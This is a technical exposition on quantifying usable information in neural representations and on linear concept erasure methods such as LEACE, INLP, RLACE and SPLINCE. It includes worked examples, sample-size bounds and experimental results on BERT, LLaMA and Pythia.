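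Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because they feared that a complex one would learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation holds. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this concern by measuring only what a representation adds to a baseline. Strong probes are even more important for showing that information is absent, since a weak probe's failure is little evidence of absence.

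Even a strong probe can fall short of the best in its family. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, acknowledge that training a neural network does not necessarily find the best predictor, and Frey and Ethayarajh say the same of large language models. Linear classifiers are an exception because minimising their average surprise is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. This is one reason the strongest results on absence concern linear predictors.

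Training a model for too long can also make the estimate of usable information too low. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After ten passes through the data, the V-information estimates were lowest for all four, though accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had become less certain of the right answers long before they started to choose wrong ones. An auditor who looked only at the final estimate would have underestimated how much information the models could extract.

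A probe may also fail because it was trained on too few examples. V-information does not capture this, because it is defined by the best predictor in the family, regardless of how much data it takes to find it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proposed a measure for an agent that starts with some beliefs and updates them on a limited number of labelled examples. The measure can be negative when there are few examples, and under fairly general conditions it converges to V-information as the number grows.

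To adapt their illustration, suppose an agent sees which of twelve cities a person lives in and has to predict the birth city. The two are unrelated, but the agent initially believes that a match is twice as likely as any other single city. It scores −0.03 bits because it would predict better if it ignored the city of residence. In their experiments on grammatical labels, representations from the language model BERT gave an agent with very little data less information than a simple categorical distribution did. A claim of absence based on a small training set may therefore hold only for attackers with equally little data.

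### How many samples a claim of absence needs

Even if training finds the best predictor for a sample, the sample may be unrepresentative. Xu and colleagues bound this error. Let $N$ be the number of samples and $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$ the V-information computed from them, and suppose that every log-probability the family assigns lies between $-B$ and $B$. For any $\delta$ below 0.5, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

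$$\bigl|I_{\mathcal{V}}-\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\bigr|\;\le\;4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely the family can fit random noise on $N$ samples. It is larger for more flexible families.

The other term is large enough to cause trouble by itself. Suppose the target is a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, so that the V-information can be at most $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats. Let $B=5$ nats, which means that no predictor gives any answer a probability below 0.7 percent. With $\delta=0.05$ and $N=10{,}000$,

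$$2\cdot 5\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.245\text{ nats}.$$

A measured score of zero would therefore be compatible with 0.245 nats of usable information. A classifier that is right 83 percent of the time, and assigns that probability to each prediction, gets about this much. An auditor needs about 6 million samples to reduce the term to 0.01 nats, which is still enough for 57 percent accuracy. These figures leave out the Rademacher term and hold with only 90 percent confidence.

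For discrete targets, the same proof gives half the error, because log-probabilities are never positive and so span only half the assumed range. About 1.5 million samples are then enough for an error of 0.01 nats. Kaleem tried to make his models forget the birth cities of 48 people. With 48 samples, the halved term is still 1.77 nats, out of a possible $\ln 12\approx 2.48$. A developer can also shrink the bound by lowering $B$, but the claim then no longer covers very confident predictors.

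Proving presence requires far less data because it concerns a single predictor chosen before the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, implies that 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate that predictor's average surprise to within 0.061 nats with 95 percent confidence. This bound has no Rademacher term. If a probe scores 0.3 nats on the balanced question, then at least 0.239 nats are usable, at the same confidence level.

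Published tests often use a simpler rule. Zhang and colleagues say that a dataset has no usable information about a label if the estimate is below 0.01 bits. They apply this rule to the dataset at hand and refer readers to Xu and colleagues' bound for generalising beyond it. A claim about a model must generalise, because attackers can ask questions that the auditor never tested.

### Leaks about single items

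V-information is an average, so it can be small even when there is a serious leak about one person. Suppose a probe can name the birth city of one person in a thousand with certainty but can only guess among the twelve cities for everyone else. It obtains $\log_2 12\approx 3.58$ bits about that person and none about the others, so the average is 0.0036 bits, well below the 0.01-bit threshold.

Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced *pointwise V-information* (PVI) to score single items. Let $g$ be the family's best predictor without the input and $g'$ its best predictor with it. For an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$,

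$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 g'[x](y).$$

To compute PVI, a researcher trains one model on inputs and answers and another on answers alone, then compares the probabilities they assign to the correct answer on held-out data. The average PVI over the whole distribution is the V-information. An item has a negative PVI when the predictor assigns the correct answer a lower probability with the input than without it. Some strongly negative scores in the paper's tests came from mistakes in the data. In a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed." scored −3.5 bits because someone had wrongly marked it ungrammatical.

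An auditor could use PVI to set a limit for each item as well as for the average. The scores become less reliable as usable information becomes scarce. Different models' scores for the same items had a correlation above 0.8 on the sentence-pair task, which had plenty of usable information, and between 0.4 and 0.65 on the grammar task, which had less. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the correlation to approach zero when no information is usable. If one person's score keeps standing out when an auditor retrains the probe from different starting points, a real leak is more likely than noise.

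The average PVI of a subgroup is not the subgroup's V-information, because the predictors were optimised for the whole distribution. If an auditor trains a probe on both remembered and forgotten people and then averages its scores over the forgotten ones, the result measures how well that probe did on them, but a probe trained specifically for them might do better.

### Limiting time instead of the type of predictor

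A family such as "all linear classifiers" is of little use for describing the resources an attacker has. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead allow any program that runs within a set time limit. They object that V-entropy can limit the time needed to run a predictor, but not the time needed to find it.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be all fast programs and let $X$ contain messages encrypted with one fixed key. As in the hardwired-extractor problem, one of these programs has the key written into it, so the V-information is high even if nobody could find that program in practice.

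Finzi and colleagues consider every program $P$ that can generate data and compute its probability within a time limit $T$. From these they select the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$, counting both the program and what it leaves unexplained:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\Bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The length of the winning program, $|P^{*}|$, is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with time $T$ can learn. The remainder, $\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^{*}(X)]$, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. An endlessly repeated pattern has little of either.

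Pseudorandom generators show that a simple calculation can create a great deal of apparent randomness for an observer with limited computing time. A generator stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a long string of $n$ bits, which polynomial-time tests can distinguish from true randomness with at most a tiny advantage $\varepsilon$. The string's Shannon entropy is at most $k$, since the seed determines it. Finzi and colleagues proved that for polynomial-time observers its entropy is more than $n-2-n\varepsilon$, which is almost the maximum, while its epiplexity stays close to a constant.

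They also define both quantities for predicting $Y$ from $X$. A developer could use this version to claim that access to the model barely lowers the time-bounded entropy of the target. The claim would cover every type of predictor that runs within the time limit, but a predictor could still have the key hardwired. Writing a 128-bit key into a program lengthens it by only about 128 bits, so the shortest description will include the key whenever doing so shortens the rest of the description by more than that. The analysis therefore has to treat the key as random, as the theorem on generators treats the seed.

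Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks, because nobody can search all programs. One of their methods estimates epiplexity as the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. As with failed predictors, a better network, or one trained differently, might find structure that the tested ones missed.

One of their experiments uses a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, that changes 48 times according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the mutual information is always as high as it can be. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, slowly improved on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30. Researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to predict, but these models' failure does not prove it.

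In another test with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly improved gradually as their computing budget grew. Models that worked through the intermediate rows did worse at first, but abruptly overtook the others once the budget passed a threshold. A target that looks random within a given time limit may therefore become predictable if the limit is raised slightly.

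## Linear guardedness: blocking every linear predictor

A calculation on the data shows whether any linear predictor can succeed, so a claim that none can does not have to rest on training probes and seeing them fail.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, based their definition of absence on V-information. Let $X$ be a representation, $Y$ the target and $r$ an eraser. The eraser *guards* the target against a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

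$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(r(X)\to Y)<\varepsilon .$$

Their family contains the *log-linear* models, better known as logistic regression. Such a model gives each possible value of $Y$ a score, a weighted sum of the coordinates of $X$ plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues also defined an empirical version, which applies the same condition to a finite dataset, but they left open to what extent guardedness on a dataset guarantees guardedness on new data.

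V-information scores predictions only by their surprise. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a more general definition, whose guarantee covers other ways of scoring too. A *loss* is a penalty for a prediction, given the true answer. It is *convex* if the loss of the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Surprise and squared error are both convex. A linear predictor has the form $\eta(x)=c+Bx$, where $c$ is a list of constants and $B$ is a matrix of weights.

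A representation *linearly guards* the target if, for every convex loss, no other representation would make the best linear predictor do worse. A constant representation, such as a vector of zeros, is the least useful because it forces every predictor to give the same answer for every input. A representation therefore linearly guards the target exactly when no linear predictor using it beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss. When the loss is surprise, this means that the V-information is exactly zero.

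### Equal means

Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation linearly guards the target if and only if its mean is the same for every class. A class is the set of all cases that share a value of the target, such as all people born in one city.

Suppose first that the means are equal, and take any linear predictor $\eta$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class $i$ this gives

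$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\eta(X),i)\mid Y=i\bigr]\;\ge\;L\bigl(c+B\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y=i],\,i\bigr)=L\bigl(c+B\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,i\bigr).$$

The prediction on the right, $c+B\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, is the same for every class. Averaging over the classes shows that always predicting this constant does at least as well as $\eta$, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under any convex loss. It is enough to look at surprise. Let $\pi_i=\Pr[Y=i]$, which must be above zero for every class. The best constant predictor gives class $i$ the probability $\pi_i$. If no linear predictor does better, a small change to the weights cannot reduce the average surprise, so its derivative with respect to the weights must be zero. For the weights that produce the score of class $i$, this *first-order condition* is

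$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi_i-\mathbf{1}[Y=i])\,X\bigr]=0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[Y=i]$ is 1 when the target is $i$ and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side equals $\pi_i\,\mathbb{E}[X]-\pi_i\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y=i]$. Dividing by $\pi_i$ gives $\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]$, which completes the proof.

Equal means are also the same thing as zero covariance between the representation and the label, since for each coordinate $X_j$

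$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,\mathbf{1}[Y=i])=\pi_i\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid Y=i]-\mathbb{E}[X_j]\bigr).$$

The second half of the proof used only surprise, so if the V-information for linear predictors is exactly zero, linear predictors also fail under squared error and every other convex loss.

Accuracy, however, is not a convex loss. Suppose that a one-number representation of class 1 is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, while for class 0 it is 1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both means are zero, so the number linearly guards the class. But if the classes are equally common, the rule "negative means class 1" is right two thirds of the time, while a blind guess is right half the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because a constant prediction minimises its log loss, but a search for the most accurate cut-off would. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues,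 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which can also differ from 0.5 when the means are equal. *MANCE* (2026) describes LEACE as leaving no linear classifier above majority-class accuracy, which is too strong if it includes every linear cut-off rule.

For a numerical target such as age, the theorem holds only for squared error. Zero covariance then means that linear regression has an $R^2$ of zero.

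### The least damaging eraser

The theorem turns erasure into an algebra problem. Let the eraser be $r(x)=Px+b$, where $P$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector, and let $\Sigma_{XY}$ be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of $X$ and the class indicators. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(r(X),Y)=P\,\Sigma_{XY}$, the eraser makes the representation linearly guarded exactly when

$$P\,\Sigma_{XY}=0.$$

With $k$ classes, the columns of $\Sigma_{XY}$ add up to zero, so at most $k-1$ of them are linearly independent. An eraser therefore never has to remove more than eleven dimensions to guard the label for which of twelve cities someone was born in, even from a representation with thousands of dimensions.

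Erasing a target with more dimensions can remove far more of the representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the target is a vector with as many coordinates as the representation, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is invertible. Only $P=0$ then satisfies the condition, which erases the whole representation even though some of the covariances are small.

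Usually many matrices satisfy the condition. LEACE (*least-squares concept erasure*) is the eraser among them that minimises the average squared change, $\mathbb{E}\,\|r(X)-X\|^2$. To derive it, we subtract the mean from $X$ and then *whiten* it, which means multiplying by a matrix $W=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$ that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. We then rotate the axes so that the first $\ell$ of them span the directions in which the whitened data covary with the target. The remaining axes have zero covariance with the target. We call the new coordinates $S_1,\dots,S_d$.

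Every original coordinate is a weighted sum $X_i=\sum_j m_{ij}S_j$, and a linear eraser replaces it with another weighted sum, $\sum_j a_{ij}S_j$. For the result to have zero covariance with the target, $a_{ij}$ must be zero for each of the first $\ell$ coordinates. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_j (a_{ij}-m_{ij})\,S_j\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\sum_j (a_{ij}-m_{ij})^2 .$$

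The best choice is to leave all the other weights as they were. LEACE therefore whitens the data, deletes the coordinates that covary with the target, and undoes the whitening:

$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions to be deleted. If the data has no variance in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. The derivation handles each coordinate separately, so weighting errors in some coordinates more heavily than in others does not change the solution.

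### Four points by hand

This example is adapted from Belrose and colleagues. Class 1 consists of the points (2, 1) and (0, −1), and class 0 of (0, 1) and (−2, −1), with all four points equally likely. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is 1 for both points in class 1 and −1 for both in class 0, so a linear predictor can classify every point correctly.

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the overall mean is (0, 0). The covariance matrix and the whitening matrix are

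$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

After whitening, the class means lie at $\pm(2,-1)/\sqrt5$, so the direction to delete is $(2,-1)$. The table shows how each point changes over the three steps. The two middle columns are multiplied by $\sqrt5$ to avoid fractions.

| Class | Original | Whitened | Projected | Unwhitened |
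|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, −1) | (1, −3) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (−2, −1) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |

LEACE maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_2)$. Every point moves a distance of 1, so the mean squared change is 1. An orthogonal projection that removes the difference between the class means would map each point to $(0,x_2)$, and the mean squared change would be 2. LEACE does better because $x_2$ has zero covariance with the class but is correlated with $x_1$, so it can partly replace the deleted coordinate.

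In this example the two classes become identical, so even an extractor with unlimited computation could not tell them apart, but the theorem does not guarantee this in general. If the points of class 1 are (3, 2) and (−1, −2) instead, the class means stay the same, and LEACE again maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_2)$. Class 1 then ends up at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and class 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, but an extractor can still identify the class from the absolute value of either coordinate.

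### From repeated projection to LEACE

Earlier linear erasure methods trained classifiers to find the directions to remove. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the target, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left. One round is often not enough, because several directions may each predict the target to some extent.

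The four points show how this can remove more than necessary. The first classifier uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting it away puts all points on the diagonal, but the class means are then (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a linear predictor can still do better than a constant. A second round removes the diagonal as well, which moves every point to the origin. The mean squared change is 3, compared with 1 for LEACE.

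In experiments on gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection along the difference between the class means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The equal-means theorem, proved the following year, explains why one projection is enough when the target has two values.

RLACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), treats erasure as a game between a projection of fixed rank, chosen to hide the target, and a linear classifier trained to predict it. The set of such projections is not convex, which makes the game hard to solve. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) explains that RLACE therefore searches a larger, convex set that contains them. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* found that removing one dimension was enough to hide gender from linear classifiers.

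Belrose and colleagues compared how well the three methods remove gender information from BERT's last-layer representations of short biographies. Only LEACE reduced a logistic regression classifier to chance at predicting gender while changing the representations little. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

Erasing gender only slightly reduced the accuracy of a classifier that predicted profession, from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Within each profession, the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The guarantee does not rule this out, because erasure equalises averages over the whole dataset and not within each profession.

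In another BERT experiment, the target for erasure was a word's part of speech, with 18 categories. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT relies on parts of speech. Erasing with INLP harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while erasing with LEACE harmed them most at layer 11.

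### Scrubbing every layer

Applying another linear map to a linearly guarded representation leaves the class means equal, so it cannot make the target linearly predictable again. However, the next layer of a neural network is not linear. In the altered example above, a layer that computes absolute values would let a linear predictor read the class again.

Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They fitted an eraser to the first layer's input, applied it, and ran the erased activations through that layer. They then fitted the next eraser to the resulting input to the second layer, and repeated the process through the last layer. Each eraser changes the activations that reach later layers, so the later erasers might have failed if they had fitted them all to the original model.

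They tested scrubbing on two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, with part of speech as the target. For each model, they used about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and about 4.2 million more to measure how well the model predicted text. The table gives the average prediction loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an earlier eraser that also satisfies the equal-means condition but uses an orthogonal projection. The random control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The last row is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

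| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random control | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

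Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, since removing random directions did almost no harm. They add that using only SAL would have led them to overestimate this reliance, because SAL damages other features more than LEACE does. LEACE may have the same problem to a lesser degree. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context, which is hard to explain by the loss of parts of speech alone.

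Scrubbing with LEACE also made the activations grow out of control at some layers. The researchers fixed this by using a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and an orthogonal projection that also satisfies $P\,\Sigma_{XY}=0$. The guarantee still holds because any weighted average of two such matrices satisfies the same condition.

Scrubbing equalises the class means at every layer on the data used for fitting. A linear predictor given the inputs to all the layers at once also fails, because the means of the combined vector are equal too. But part of speech is a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower ones. The results do not show whether scrubbing could remove something like a person's birth city from a model's behaviour.

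### Keeping a related task

LEACE changes the representation as little as possible overall, but it takes no account of which parts are useful. SPLINCE, proposed by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, adds a second condition. If $U$ is the label of a task that should keep working, the eraser must satisfy

$$P\,\Sigma_{XY}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XU}=\Sigma_{XU}.$$

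Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one with the smallest average squared change to the representation. No matrix satisfies both if the target and the task covary with the representation along the same direction. If the directions are close but not identical, a matrix exists but distorts the representation. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that a linear map that keeps one direction exactly and erases another must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For $\rho=0.99$, the factor is about 7.

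SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same directions and differ only in how they treat the rest. Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained without *regularisation* (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either eraser, because an invertible linear map converts one eraser's output into the other's. In tests on chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the AUROC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two. Choosing SPLINCE over LEACE may therefore give a developer a more useful model, but it does not support a stronger claim that the knowledge is absent.

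The difference matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models the start of a sentence about someone in a given profession and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep the influence of facts (waitresses are women). In Llama 2 7B, each extra point on their stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and each extra point on their factual scale multiplied them by 15.71. LEACE changed these factors to 0.85 and 12.14, and SPLINCE changed them to 0.79 and 24.27. In Llama 3 8B, LEACE lowered the factual factor from 19.02 to 7.68, and SPLINCE lowered it to 13.43.

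SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence in both models but did not keep it constant, even though it preserved the covariance exactly. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when the second condition helps and that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

LEACE remains in use in 2026, often as part of a larger method. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that one way of steering generative models away from a concept is identical to LEACE when the data are white and have mean zero. *MANCE* applies LEACE first, then targets differences that nonlinear probes can use. Erasing more than differences in means does not always work better. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), LEACE reliably made features harder for neural networks to learn, while all the erasers that also targeted quadratic features sometimes backfired.

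### What the certificate covers

Suppose a developer fits LEACE to 10,000 representations of biographies from one layer of a model and publishes the erased versions. The developer can then certify that no linear predictor can predict gender from these vectors better than a constant under any convex loss. Because this is a theorem, it holds no matter how many linear probes other people train. It does not cover other concepts, other layers, new data or nonlinear predictors.

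The guarantee is exact only on the sample used to fit the eraser. He et al. erased attributes such as smiling from representations of face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On the fitting data, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. The guarantee ensures this result, so an auditor learns nothing by repeating the test on the fitting data. On photographs of new people, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model.

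The leak on new data comes from errors in the estimated class means. In whitened coordinates, He and colleagues estimate the squared distance that remains between the true means as roughly

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p\,(1-p)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ the number of fitting examples and $p$ the share of them in one of the two classes. As long as the original signal was strong compared with the estimation error, its strength makes no difference. With 768 dimensions and equally common classes that follow a bell curve, 10,000 examples could leave a linear reader with an AUROC of up to about 0.65, and a million examples with about 0.52. He and colleagues treat such figures as a rough upper limit, because an attacker would also have to estimate the remaining direction.

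A developer who publishes a fixed set of vectors can avoid the problem by fitting the eraser to that set. This does not work for a language model that keeps receiving new text, and its users may write about topics for which the class means differ from those in the fitting data. Further training also invalidates the certificate. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that a network can learn to move the information into directions that a fixed eraser does not remove. Its method refits the eraser every five passes through the training data.

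Guarding two concepts separately does not guard their combination. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for French women and German men and −1 for German women and French men, with all four groups equally common. Its mean is zero for each gender and for each nationality, so it linearly guards both. But it still distinguishes French women and German men from the other two groups. To guard the combination, the developer has to treat it as a single concept with four classes.

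Nonlinear predictors can do much better. On the same face photographs, small neural networks recovered the erased attributes with an average AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903. Even a linear predictor can gain an advantage if it is also given a related label.

The certificate applies only to people who see the representation after erasure. The layers before the eraser still compute the original vector, so anyone with the model's weights can run those layers and read the target from their output. Linear guardedness therefore suits a hospital that shares representations of X-rays but keeps the model and images private. It offers little protection when a developer publishes the weights.

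## What happens when the predictor is stronger than the class guarded against

People who receive a representation usually train a classifier on it for some other task and use the classifier's output, rather than just applying one linear predictor. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether that output can reveal a target that is guarded in the representation itself. For example, if an eraser has hidden gender from linear predictors, the labels from a sentiment classifier trained on the erased vectors might still reveal it.

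### Adding one more classifier

Let $Y$ be the target and $\hat U$ the label that the new classifier outputs. When both have only two values, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the label cannot leak more than the representation does. The proof covers a simplified family of *discretised* log-linear models. Each of these draws a linear boundary and gives class 1 a fixed probability $\delta$ on one side and $1-\delta$ on the other. A second model that reads only the label can follow the first classifier's boundary, reverse it or ignore it. In each case, a single discretised model could have made the same predictions directly from the representation, so

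$$I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(\hat U\to Y)\;\le\;I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(r(X)\to Y)\;<\;\varepsilon.$$

The result does not hold for ordinary logistic regression. An earlier example showed that a number can have the same mean in both classes even though its sign often reveals the class. If the number is −1 in 99 percent of class 1 and 99 in the other 1 percent, and class 0 has the opposite signs, a binary classifier that outputs only the sign reveals 0.92 bits about the class, while logistic regression on the number itself extracts none. Discretised models also use only which side of the boundary the number falls on, so this representation would not count as guarded against them.

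Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version for accuracy. Suppose the two classes are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the class correctly more than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the time. Then the share of "yes" outputs from any binary linear classifier differs between the classes by at most $2\varepsilon$.

With more than two possible labels, the leak can be complete. Let class 1 consist of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 0 of (−1, 1) and (1, −1), all equally likely. Both means are (0, 0). Now take a classifier with four labels, one for each quadrant, whose weights are

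$$\alpha(1,1),\quad \alpha(-1,1),\quad \alpha(-1,-1),\quad \alpha(1,-1).$$

For the point (1, 1), the four scores are $2\alpha$, 0, $-2\alpha$ and 0, so the first label is the most probable, at 99.5 percent when $\alpha=3$. Each label corresponds to a quadrant, so a second log-linear model only has to assign the first and third quadrants to class 1.

Earlier work assumed that the last layer of a language model could not recover a linearly erased concept, because that layer is linear. A linear predictor cannot recover the concept from the layer's scores, but choosing the label with the highest score is a nonlinear step.

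The construction works whenever linear boundaries divide the space into $K$ regions that each contain only one class. For an evenly split binary target, some log-linear classifier with $K$ labels then reveals arbitrarily close to the full 1 bit. The proof does not use guardedness, so a stricter tolerance in the linear guarantee would not prevent the leak.

Real representations may not divide so neatly, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on BERT representations of short biographies. After they erased gender with RLACE, log-linear models predicted it at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained two log-linear models as a chain. The first assigned each biography one of $K$ labels, and the second predicted gender from the label alone. With $K$ between 4 and 8, the chain recovered almost all the information about gender.

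The researchers trained those labels to reveal gender, so the experiment does not show that a classifier trained to predict professions would leak as much. In a separate test with 15 pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, two-way classifiers trained to predict profession leaked much less about gender than two-way classifiers trained to reveal it.

### Guarding against a longer list of features

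A developer could respond by guarding against more predictors. Let $\varphi(x)$ be any list of features computed from a representation, such as its coordinates together with their squares and pairwise products. The equal-means theorem applies to $\varphi(X)$ as it does to $X$. No predictor of the form $c+B\varphi(x)$ beats the best constant under any convex loss if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)\mid Y=i]=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)]\qquad\text{for every class } i.$$

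This guards against exactly the predictors that are linear in $\varphi$. In the four-quadrant example, adding $x_1x_2$ to the list exposes the leak, because the mean of $x_1x_2$ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

However, even an enormous list may miss the one feature that matters. Let a representation consist of 20 independent random bits, each written as +1 or −1, and let the label be the product of all 20. For any subset $S$ of the positions, let $\chi_S$ be the product of the bits in $S$. There are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ such products, counting the empty one, which is always 1. Since the label $Y$ is itself the full product, and multiplying a bit by itself gives 1, $\chi_S Y$ is the product of the bits *outside* $S$. Therefore

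$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\mid Y=\pm1]=\mathbb{E}[\chi_S]\pm\mathbb{E}[\chi_{S^c}],$$

where $S^c$ is the set of positions outside $S$. A product of one or more random bits averages zero, so for every subset except the empty and the full one, both terms vanish and the class means agree. The empty product is 1 in both classes. A test of these 1,048,575 features finds no difference at all, but the full product equals the label every time.

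Any function of the 20 bits is a weighted sum of the 1,048,576 products, so the guarded family is one dimension short of containing every predictor. It includes every function of any 19 of the bits. The missing dimension is the product of all 20 bits, which takes 19 multiplications to compute.

An attacker who suspects that the label is a product of some unknown subset of the bits can easily find the subset by solving a small system of equations. With 30 labelled examples, the chance that any wrong subset fits them all is below 1 in 1,000. Other missing features can be much harder to find, and some can be hidden deliberately using cryptography.

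Erasing the label is hard only for a developer who doesn't know the rule. One who does can delete any one of the 20 bits, which leaves the other 19 independent of the label and stops even an extractor with unlimited computation.

### Erasing with kernels

A *kernel* is a function $\kappa(x,x')$ that equals the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x')$ for some feature list $\varphi$. It lets a program work with a very long or even infinite list without writing it out. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

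*Kernelized Concept Erasure* used kernels to extend RLACE to nonlinear predictors. The method removes one direction from the kernel's feature space, then trains a neural network to turn the result back into an ordinary vector. The researchers applied it to word embeddings. Before erasure, classifiers predicted a word's gender association from its embedding with over 99 percent accuracy. The table shows how accurately three kinds of classifier predicted it afterward.

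| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel, same settings | Same kernel, other settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

The small network reached 97 percent against every kernel the researchers tried, including two mixtures of kernels. They explain that each kernel and each choice of settings defines a different feature list.

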